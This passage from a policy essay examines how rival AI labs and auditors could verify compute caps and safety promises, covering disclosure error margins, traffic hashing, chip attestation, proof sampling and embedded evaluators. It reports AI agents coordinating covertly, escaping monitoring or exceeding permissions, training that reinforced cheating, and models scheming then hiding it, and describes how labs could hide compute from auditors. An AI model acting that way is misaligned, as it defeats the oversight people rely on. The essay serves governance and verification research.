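The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of its other research projects, perhaps 30, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute in that category went to capabilities work, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%. If the mislabelled part were 2%, the sample would miss it more than half the time. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project,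 it helps only if the description reveals the project's true purpose.

An outside auditor then checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version could not verify a slowdown, because limits on research would give companies a strong reason to cheat. Their 6% estimate assumes an auditor with additional measures. The figures could still be wrong because executives lied or staff hid something from them. A company could also gradually start choosing favourable labels without anyone intending to deceive. Dean and Larsen expect that having to publish would lead companies to do a good deal of internal checking, since a chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not signing something false.

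Dean and Larsen's suggestion to move the figures into financial disclosures has become more practical for at least one lab. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale in October, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #192*, and American securities law penalises false statements to investors. Dean and Larsen published their plan quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

### How much a cap might slow progress

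Publishing the shares would not slow anyone down, so Dean and Larsen pair the disclosures with a cap on capabilities work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion," by which they mean a period when AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

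The same group has estimated the effect of Amodei's waiting period, which would keep a much more capable new model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median delay at about two months for AI that fully automates AI research and three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day period that Anthropic plans to try would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run produces a delay of only two or three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

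The postponement has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. Lifland warns that if a lab delays its training runs but keeps improving its software, the unused improvements pile up and can cause a sudden jump when training resumes. All these figures are very uncertain and come from one group's model, and that group prefers compute caps. Still, taking compute away from research plausibly slows a lab more than delaying one run.

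OpenAI has suggested measuring results instead. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, it published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time, asked other labs to do the same, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It would capture gains from better algorithms, which compute accounts miss. But a rival would still need to know that the lab had reported its best model, which would require finding out what the lab's chips had been doing.

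### What a 6% error could hide

A lab with the equivalent of one million H100s has

1,000,000 × 24 × 14 = 336 million GPU-hours

in a fortnight, and 6% of that is about 20 million. With the same chip speed and 40% efficiency as in the earlier example, those hours are enough for

20 million × 3,600 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10<sup>26</sup>. In two weeks, then, the lab could hide a training run three times the size of the European threshold but less than a third of the Californian one. The hidden amount grows if the lab repeats this in every period:

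| Period | Total GPU-hours | 6% of the total | Training it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 336 million | 20 million | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 8 weeks | 1.3 billion | 81 million | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 26 weeks | 4.4 billion | 262 million | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

The lab would pass the Californian threshold in about seven weeks. This is a worst case, because it assumes that the whole error is in the lab's favour and that the lab puts all the uncounted computing power into one model.

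It also assumes that the error is 6% of all the lab's compute. Dean and Larsen's summary of the estimate could mean either that or 6% of the category the auditor is measuring. Under a 15% cap, a lab that reported 15% could be using 21% on the first reading, but only 15.9% on the second. If the larger error is the right one, rivals who wanted to keep the true share from exceeding 15% would have to set the reported limit at 9%. The lower limit would take research time from honest labs to guard against dishonest ones.

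Idle compute needs as much attention as the error, because a lab could do forbidden work on machines it had listed as switched off. In Dean and Larsen's example, the idle share is 7%, or about 24 million GPU-hours a fortnight for this lab, which is more than the 6% error. Power meters would help detect this, since a busy chip draws several times as much electricity as an idle one.

An auditor can also check the direction of the discrepancies, since honest mistakes should go in both directions. If each direction were equally likely, the odds against the meters showing more work than the log in 13 fortnights running would be about 8,000 to one. The lab would then have to find the cause, which might be a fault in the logging software and not a hidden training run.

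Even if labs accounted for their computing power perfectly, a fixed limit would soon become outdated. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that labs keep learning to train good models with less compute, so a threshold in FLOP may stop matching the risks that regulators care about. Anthropic's proposals for legislation partly allow for this. They combine a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with a company-size test of either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also wants to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on what models can do.

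### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate two questions that a single error figure runs together. One is whether a developer used its declared compute as it says. The other is whether it used any compute that it did not declare. They divide each into two subgoals:

- **1A, the origin of declared work.** Did the declared data and code really produce the models and outputs?
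- **1B, the properties of declared work.** Do the models, data and code meet the rules?
- **2A, known data centres.** Does the declared work account for everything that the chips there did?
- **2B, hidden chips.** Does the developer have secret data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

A lab's published figure of 15% could be wrong because the lab ran a different job from the one in its log, labeled capabilities research as something else, left a job out, or used chips the auditor didn't know about. Better classification would fix only the mislabeling, and better logs would not cover chips outside the logging system.

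Baker and colleagues wrote mainly about states and drew on 18 interviews with experts. They consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 5,000 H100s for two months, so it falls near the bottom of that range. They describe six layers of evidence. Each could eventually verify compliance by itself, and together they would back each other up:

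| Layer | How it works | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of the software they run | Some features are common already, but serious security problems remain and labs might have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Labs could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware |
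| Physical sensors | Instruments such as power meters estimate total use, and trusted computers repeat some of the declared work | Labs could add these to existing chips, but would probably need separate trusted computers, and technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Nearly ready; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
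| Interviews with staff | Interviewers look for inconsistent accounts | Simple and well tried; success depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with spies and intercepted communications | States do this already, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that a determined cheat could get round the hardware methods until researchers made substantial progress. That progress was still incomplete in December 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. On this view, governments that agreed to stop training today would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, though better tools would let the centres reopen.

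### Recording traffic and repeating samples

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a network method that puts a device on every cable carrying information between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of the data going in and out. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from the code. The auditor receives only the hashes and their times, and the lab keeps the data.

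Later the auditor can pick hashes at random and require the lab to produce the data behind them. The lab enters the data into a secure facility, which tests whether they match the hashes and fit the work the lab declared. The auditor learns the result without seeing the data. The lab can't alter the data in the meantime, because they would no longer match the hashes.

By the same arithmetic as for repeated red-teaming trials, 3,200 of these challenges give an auditor a 96% chance of detecting false records that make up only 0.1% of the total, however much traffic there is. For the lab with a million chips, 0.1% of a fortnight's compute is 336,000 GPU-hours, a sixtieth of what a 6% error would allow. This comparison overstates the method's precision, though, because 0.1% of traffic can represent much more than 0.1% of compute. A training run can keep thousands of chips busy while sending very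 little data out of the building.

Cankaya and colleagues designed their device to stop a lab from getting the results of a secret job out of the data centre without leaving a record. They don't claim that it would prevent the job itself. The device also changes small technical features of the traffic, such as its exact timing, because a lab could otherwise hide a message in them. Someone still has to guard the site and inspect the cables, since the design fails if data can leave the building by another route. The design deals with declared work and known data centres, but it cannot find hidden ones.

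A demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a small amount for parts. A full system would cost more because it would have to handle clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and the lab would have to store all the data an auditor might ask for.

Checking the data usually means repeating the computation. In Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the secure facility reruns random samples and compares the results with the recorded ones. For example, if a lab claims that it used a cluster only to answer customers with an approved model, running that model on the same inputs should give nearly the same answers as those recorded.

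Rerunning a declared model may not reproduce its outputs exactly, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* includes an exchange about this normal mismatch, which is about 1% in current prototypes. One side inferred that a lab could produce 1% of its outputs with an undeclared model undetected. The other replied that the 1% applies to tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up an answer, and not to whole answers. In 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, normal rounding would change about ten tokens per answer, whereas ten answers from a different model would each differ in far more places. An auditor who examined each answer separately would notice them. The reply is convincing about whole answers, but smaller changes scattered through many answers would be harder to detect.

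Cankaya's targets are for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be installed within weeks or months. For a data centre with $4 billion worth of hardware, the cost limits would be $400 million and $40 million. Random sampling keeps the running costs down, and repeated checks can be likely to expose a hidden job even if each one is weak. If each fortnight's checks had a 10% chance of exposing a hidden job, a lab that ran the job for a year would have a 94% chance of being caught.

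The two sides still have to decide what a mismatch means. It could come from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya warns that a lab could cheat safely if it could blame every mismatch on a fault, but an agreement would soon collapse if rivals treated every fault as cheating. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends in a finding of error or bad faith.

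### Records from chips and cryptographic proofs

Some chips can produce evidence about the software they run. Secure boot prevents a machine from starting with unapproved software. Confidential computing protects data while a chip is processing them, and lets the chip sign a record of the software it is running. In August 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing technology, announced TRACE, an open format for these records that it developed with AMD, Intel and others (OPAQUE, 2026). The records would cover which software ran, which policies governed it and which tools an AI agent used.

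A common format would make it easier to compare labs' evidence. But OPAQUE designed TRACE for businesses that want to control their own AI systems, and catching a lab that is trying to deceive its rivals is much harder. Signed records from 900,000 chips would not show what a lab did with another 100,000 outside the scheme. Rivals would also have to trust whoever made the chips. Google designs many of its own chips, so evidence about its work would come from hardware it controls.

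A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware, but at present it takes far too much computation to use on everything. In November Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that a particular model wrote a particular reply. A red-teamer could use it to confirm that a lab had not quietly substituted a more cautious model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The lab first spends about 39 minutes creating a cryptographic record of the model, which covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify.

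Producing FlashProve's proofs took about 72 times as much work per GPU as answering normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. But a lab could prove only a random sample of its replies. Proving one in 10,000 would add about 0.7% to the work of serving customers. The lab must not know in advance which replies the checker will choose, or it could use the approved model only for those. The proofs also cover only a finished model's answers, so they could support a claim about how a lab serves customers but not about how much training it has done.

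### What an auditor still has to take on trust

None of these tools can determine whether a project counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product and may also prevent accidents. Dean and Larsen count such work as capabilities research, which stops a lab from relabelling its most valuable projects as safety research. But under a cap, a useful safety project would compete for compute with training stronger models. This conflicts with one aim of Casper, Bailey and Schreier in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, which is to avoid discouraging responsible efforts to reduce risk. They also want accounting rules to leave less room for gaming and to work consistently across companies and jurisdictions.

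AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes requiring labs to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, perhaps starting at 5% and rising to 25%, and to publish the code and results. A lab that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every competitor, so an auditor would mainly have to check that the lab had published everything. However, researchers might avoid using the lab's best code and algorithms because publication would reveal them, and the safety work would then be less relevant to the models that matter most. The group would allow some exceptions and adjust them with experience.

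Auditors also depend on the labs for evidence. If an auditor begins with the lab's own log, even a perfect check will miss whatever the lab left out. Customers who pay for a model's hidden reasoning have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the company that bills them also counts the tokens. An auditor of compute can do better by starting with records that other companies made, such as invoices for chips, electricity bills and cloud contracts. If these imply 336 million GPU-hours and the log covers only 310 million, the lab has to account for the other 26 million. The method is still rough, since Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's power use among the open research problems.

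Auditors may also need the lab's money and models. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's payment doesn't show that METR was lenient. Reading millions of log entries takes a lot of AI, though, and an auditor who gets that AI from the lab under investigation may have to stop if the lab cuts off access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on checking AI systems, notes that outside evaluators often have few resources and see little of how labs develop their models. California's SB 813 provides for certified independent verifiers by 2028, a year after Dean and Larsen want their cap to begin.

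A lab's compute figures are commercially sensitive. The share of compute given to each use reveals less than the total, but a rival with both could calculate how much compute the lab had for customers and estimate what it cost to serve them. From one fortnight to the next, a sudden fall in research compute might mean that a large training run had finished and a product launch was near, and a rise in idle compute might mean that a new data centre was about to open. Labs could publish the figures later, or as ranges, and give the exact numbers only to the auditor. They would also need legal advice, because competition law can restrict what rivals tell each other about their capacity.

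Cloud companies are well placed to check labs' computing totals, because they know how many chips they rent out and to whom. They could also help expose a lab that splits a large job into smaller ones to stay below a limit. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect such splitting.

But some of these suppliers compete with their customers. Anthropic uses Google's TPU chips, and *AI #192* lists a new $63 billion debt deal to pay for more of them. Google might therefore have good evidence about part of Anthropic's compute, while Anthropic would have no similar evidence about Google, which runs its models in its own data centres. Under a fair agreement, suppliers would send their records straight to the auditor, and labs that own their data centres would have to hand over equivalent records of purchases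 and power use.

### Rival companies instead of rival states

Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its companies conspire to deceive another government that would steal their secrets if it could. Competing labs in one country have an easier problem, because their government can demand records, question employees under oath and punish false statements, all without new technology. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify how a company divides its compute.

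Hidden data centres are also a smaller worry between labs in one country than between rival states. A site with 100,000 chips needs land, permits, a large electricity supply and a lot of equipment, and a regulator could ask the suppliers about all of it. Hardware is easier to trust too. Two American labs that both buy from Nvidia can rely on the same chips, whereas China and the United States might each suspect the other of tampering with any hardware it had made.

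Companies that face legal penalties for lying may be able to manage with less detailed evidence than rival states. Cankaya expects totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, to be too coarse to stop covert development by a rival state, and wants records of individual computing jobs. Companies facing legal penalties could probably use the published split to check a broad cap on research, but they would still need job records to check a ban on a single training run.

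Companies are worse placed than governments in other ways. They have no intelligence services, so they lose one of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification. They also compete for the same customers and staff, which makes ordinary business information more sensitive than it would be between governments.

The legal advantages also apply only within one country. A lab can rent compute abroad, where a court at home may find it harder to obtain records. An American scheme would not cover Chinese developers, and an agreement that included them would need the stronger methods designed for states. Dean and Larsen hope that labs will start by accounting for their compute voluntarily and find the faults early, so that a later law requiring these accounts would be quicker to write and more likely to work.

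## What seconded engineers and embedded evaluators can see

An auditor can learn from compute records that a job ran on 40,000 chips for a week, but not always why the lab ran it. Someone working in the building could ask the engineer who started the job, read the messages in which the team planned it, and notice if the two accounts differed. A lab could get this kind of evidence about a competitor by lending it an engineer, or by relying on an independent evaluator who works there.

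### How a two-way secondment would work

Two labs might each send two engineers to work at the other for six months. The home lab would keep paying its engineers and could recall them. The host lab would give them desks and accounts, and could send them home if they broke its rules.

The engineers could observe, working through a written list of the host's promises, or they could work in the host's safety team. A working engineer would probably learn more, because people explain their problems to someone who is helping to solve them. But that engineer would also be improving a competitor's product and might grow loyal to the new team. An observer could stay neutral more easily, but the host could also more easily withhold information from them.

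Seconded engineers should get the access they need to check the host's promises. If the host has promised not to use a new model in its own research for 60 days, the engineers need the job logs and a list of who can run the model. They don't need the training recipe, though the logs may reveal part of it.

The reporting line is harder to design. If the engineers tell their home lab everything, the host will treat them as spies, but if they report only to the host, the home lab learns nothing. One compromise is a fixed form on which the engineer reports, for each promise, whether the host kept it, broke it or refused to provide the evidence. The host keeps the details unless the labs disagree, in which case an outside arbitrator sees them. The agreement also has to say what the engineers may work on after they return, and whether the host may hire them.

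Nuclear plant operators lend staff to inspect one another's sites, but no frontier AI lab appears to have announced a similar exchange with a competitor. The closest evidence of what seconded engineers could see comes from embedded evaluators.

### Three visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

In early 2026 David Rein, a researcher at METR, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents. METR (2026) reports that Rein found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published risk report, and that Anthropic fixed some of them. Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, but some of his colleagues at METR received only a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

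A similar pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August, with one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the two researchers could see OpenAI's internal code, documentation and monitoring settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They estimated how much of the agents' work the monitoring system covered, and found several new weaknesses that agents could have used to escape monitoring or exceed their permissions. The pilot began the day OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and it covered the monitoring system as it had been until then, not the improvements OpenAI was already making.

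OpenAI kept tight control of the visit. According to CNA, the researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this. A rival relying on this exercise would know that the weaknesses existed in July but could not confirm that they had been fixed.

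The third visit was the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack itself. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI for a total of six days. They used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct the message board on which the agents had coordinated, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. If all three worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours, or less than seven minutes per transcript. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents. Greenblatt later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

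The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI could address it. OpenAI's report, published the same day, described complex cheating that had become more common during a training run used to develop the model responsible, and said that training had then reinforced it. This may be what a competitor most needed to know, but the outside team had no mandate to check it.

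The investigation was more open about redactions than the monitoring pilot. OpenAI could redact the published report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a similar statement. Such a statement is almost no burden on a lab and lets readers know whether the missing parts matter, so any mutual monitoring agreement should require one.

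Together, the visits are good evidence that one or two capable people with deep access can find real faults within weeks. They are weaker evidence that such people could check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down. The researchers were testing defences against badly behaved AI agents, in companies that had invited them to look for faults. Checking a promise to slow down could mean looking for something the company's leaders wanted to hide.

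### Accenture and the evaluators' open letter

Anthropic described much wider access when it named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and speak directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

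Accenture was already tied to Anthropic through the joint business group, and it also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company is therefore the other's customer, and a harsh report could damage both sides of the relationship.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

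- Evaluators should control what they write and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies could redact reports only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.
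- Companies should not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive a dispute.
- Evaluators should have the access of a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Accenture's commercial ties are hard to reconcile with the first condition. An engineer from a rival lab would more clearly fail it, because a frontier lab employs them. Some signatories run groups, including Transluce and AVERI, that would do the evaluations instead, so those signatories have an interest in excluding competitors. The condition is still sensible, because an evaluator whose employer would lose business by criticising a lab will have trouble persuading outsiders that the lab is safe.

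Funding is a difficulty. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic wants pooled or government funding in the long run, and was discussing a role for METR that METR would fund itself. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested a rule that audited companies can pay an auditor but not choose it.

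Control over publication varies even between evaluations by the same group. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit a later summary about Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final version. The second arrangement is better for a rival that has to rely on the result, because the evaluator has final approval of the text.

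### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

The four groups that OpenAI brought in on 16 November have different jobs. Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and will separately check whether OpenAI's monitoring can detect such behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro, so its work is closer to consulting than to monitoring.

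Apollo had argued in July for outsiders to examine the whole training run and not just the finished model. It expects that a model may start to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it, or lose the habit, before anyone tests the final version. MINT Research describes three levels of access that Apollo wants. At the first, the evaluator tests unfinished versions of the model. At the second, the evaluator also examines the training data, the reward signals and records of what the model did during training. At the third, the evaluator reviews the developer's conduct, including each change that staff made after a warning sign. A developer may have a good reason each time it trains away suspicious reasoning and still end up teaching the model to conceal that reasoning. An outsider would need the third level of access to see this pattern.

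Apollo's agreement covers parts of this, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to enforce, because Apollo can't easily judge the reason for withholding a document it hasn't seen. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence published with them.

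OpenAI also selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, and Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The choice of interviewees can matter more than the number. Suppose that 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers know about a project that breaks a promise. An evaluator who picks 12 people at random has a chance of

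1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup> ≈ 46%

of meeting at least one who knows. With 40 interviews, the chance rises to almost 90%. If the lab picks the 12, it can reduce the chance to zero without asking anybody to lie. Someone who knows may still say nothing, of course, so these figures are upper limits.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners but agrees with other critics that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, did not mention the pledge. The agreements can support those commitments and still fall short of the pledge, because the Accord asks only for an outsider to assess a company's controls. An Illinois law signed in July sets a similarly modest legal minimum. From 2028, it will require frontier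 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries.

### Testing without letting anyone in

An evaluator can test a lab's model without entering the lab, as AVERI did in a pilot with Google in the summer of 2026. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on safety questions that Google could not see. Both sides first approved the code for the test. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its contents private while processing them. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and neither side published a score.

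Running the tests inside an enclave largely prevents a lab from learning a rival's tests, as it would if the rival ran them through the lab's API. The extra computation was estimated at less than 5%, and legal agreements and code review accounted for most of the cost. But AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to verify that the enclave was genuine. The method also covers only finished models, so it could not reveal that a lab was training a forbidden model in another building.

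The arrangements differ in ways that would matter to a rival deciding how far to rely on them:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What outsiders see | Who controls publication | Who checks the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | METR takes no money from AI companies | Part of the monitoring and security systems | Anthropic got the full report; METR later published more detail | METR reported that Anthropic had fixed some faults |
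| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | METR takes no money from AI companies | Internal code, documents and about a dozen staff | OpenAI could redact the public summary | Nobody outside OpenAI, when the summary appeared |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI paid for $400,000 of tokens | Records of what the agents did, but not how training caused it | OpenAI could redact; the investigators said whether it mattered | Outside the agreed scope |
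| Accenture at Anthropic, from September | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | No reporting standard yet | No standard yet |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November | METR takes no money from AI companies | Models, records and staff agreed with OpenAI | Apollo writes its own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence | Not among the announced tasks |
| AVERI at Google, summer 2026 | AVERI took no payment | A finished model's answers to secret questions | The partners published the method but no score | Not part of the test |

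The last column is the weakest. A second visit using the original report would take far less time than the first, and would let others rely on a company's statement that it had fixed a fault.

### Inspecting the whole lab

In August 2026 AI Frontiers published a plan for whole-lab inspection, which goes well beyond any of these pilots. The United States and China would send inspectors into each other's frontier labs, where they would see about as much as a company's head of security. The inspectors would have read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could walk around the offices and data centres and question staff.

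The article argues that this would be quick to set up because most labs already record employees' screens and keystrokes and log experiments to track compute use. Inspectors would first check whether the jobs that used the most compute were capabilities research. They could also check limits on how long AI agents may work alone, and compare a model before and after its later stages of training. AI agents would help search the records. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare the chips at known sites with the manufacturers' sales records, then look at satellite images and electricity use.

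Whole-lab inspection could check compliance with detailed rules, which a table of compute shares cannot show, and it could begin without new hardware. A human inspector can also ask why a project exists. But the inspectors would depend heavily on the labs' own monitoring, and METR found weaknesses in that monitoring at both companies it visited. They would also have vastly more material to review than the three people who had six days at OpenAI, and would rely even more on AI agents to read it.

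AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted nuclear warheads at each other's bases. There is little argument about what counts as a warhead, but inspectors who had to sort experiments into safety and capabilities work would face the same ambiguity as auditors of compute.

The plan's answer to worries about secrecy also suits states better than companies. It assumes each government could steal most of the other's AI secrets anyway, through spies and cyberattacks, so inspections would reveal little more. A company can't lawfully do that to a competitor. Giving Google's engineers read-only access to all of OpenAI's messages would be a huge change, and OpenAI would have good reason to refuse. A version for companies would need narrower access or inspectors who work for neither side.

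### What a rival's engineer would add

An engineer from another frontier lab has recently worked on building the same kind of system. If the host explains that a large cluster sat idle for ten days because of a networking fault, someone who has fixed such faults can tell whether ten days is believable. An evaluator who has never managed a large training run may have to accept the explanation. This advantage is greatest for promises about compute and pace, because checking them requires knowing how labs work in practice.

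A seconded engineer's advantage over an outside evaluator is smaller when the task is detecting hidden misbehaviour by models. Apollo argues that detecting scheming is far removed from making products, and that an outside group can build up the skill by studying several companies. A seconded engineer would know only two companies, their employer and their host.

A rival also has a stronger motive to look hard. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to ask awkward questions, and the open letter's demand for protection from retaliation suggests that evaluators take this risk seriously. A seconded engineer would still be paid by the home lab whatever the host thought. If the host expelled the engineer unfairly, the home lab could expel the host's engineer in return. As with red-teaming, someone other than the rival should judge the findings.

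At Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two outsiders with no competing product found new weaknesses in three weeks. Supporters of secondment would have to show that a rival's engineers, with their extra skill, would find others. Two labs could test this in a small trial by giving a seconded engineer and an independent evaluator the same system for the same three weeks, then comparing lists of the weaknesses each one found. If the lists were nearly identical, the labs would have little reason to let a competitor in.

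### Leaks and divided loyalty

Escorts and company laptops make it hard to copy files, but engineers can still remember what they see. The most valuable secret may fit in a sentence, such as the fact that a certain training method works at large scale or that an expensive one failed. An evaluator from a non-profit has little use for that knowledge without changing jobs, but a seconded engineer could use it on the first day back at their own lab, perhaps without meaning to.

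AI Frontiers, however, says that information already flows freely between labs as employees change jobs and publish research. It gives no figures, but the point is hard to dispute. If 100 engineers a year leave a lab for its competitors, two visiting engineers who stay for six months add little to the number of outsiders who know its secrets.

The fact that employees already move between labs is a good answer to the fear of leaks only if visitors see about as much as an ordinary employee does. Someone who leaves a lab usually knows one team's work well, and that knowledge starts to go out of date at once. An inspector with access to every team's logs would know far more, and a rotation of secondees would keep their home lab's knowledge current.

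The labs seem willing to accept some of this risk. For METR's report on February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave one evaluator access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Rein, who tested Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, also co-wrote the account of the OpenAI pilot that began in July. Accenture will also work with other AI developers in similar roles, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Labs will evidently admit an outsider who also learns their competitors' secrets, at least if the outsider's employer doesn't build frontier models, but they have not shown the same willingness to admit each other's staff.

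Divided loyalty would be a problem even if nothing leaked. A seconded engineer might learn that the host is about to halve its prices. The engineer's employer would badly want to know, but the host's confidentiality terms forbid telling it. A rule that limits reports to the promises listed in the agreement can settle that case. The rule works less well if the engineer sees a danger that isn't listed, such as an agent that has escaped from a test. For such dangers, the agreement should name a government office or a neutral body that the engineer can tell without either lab's permission.

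A host might also try to hire a good secondee, and the secondee would learn which of the host's staff were worth hiring. The labs could promise not to recruit from each other, but such promises raise legal problems. Each extra account also adds a security risk, because a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could take it over. Read-only accounts with no access to model weights would limit the damage.

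### Ways to reduce the risk

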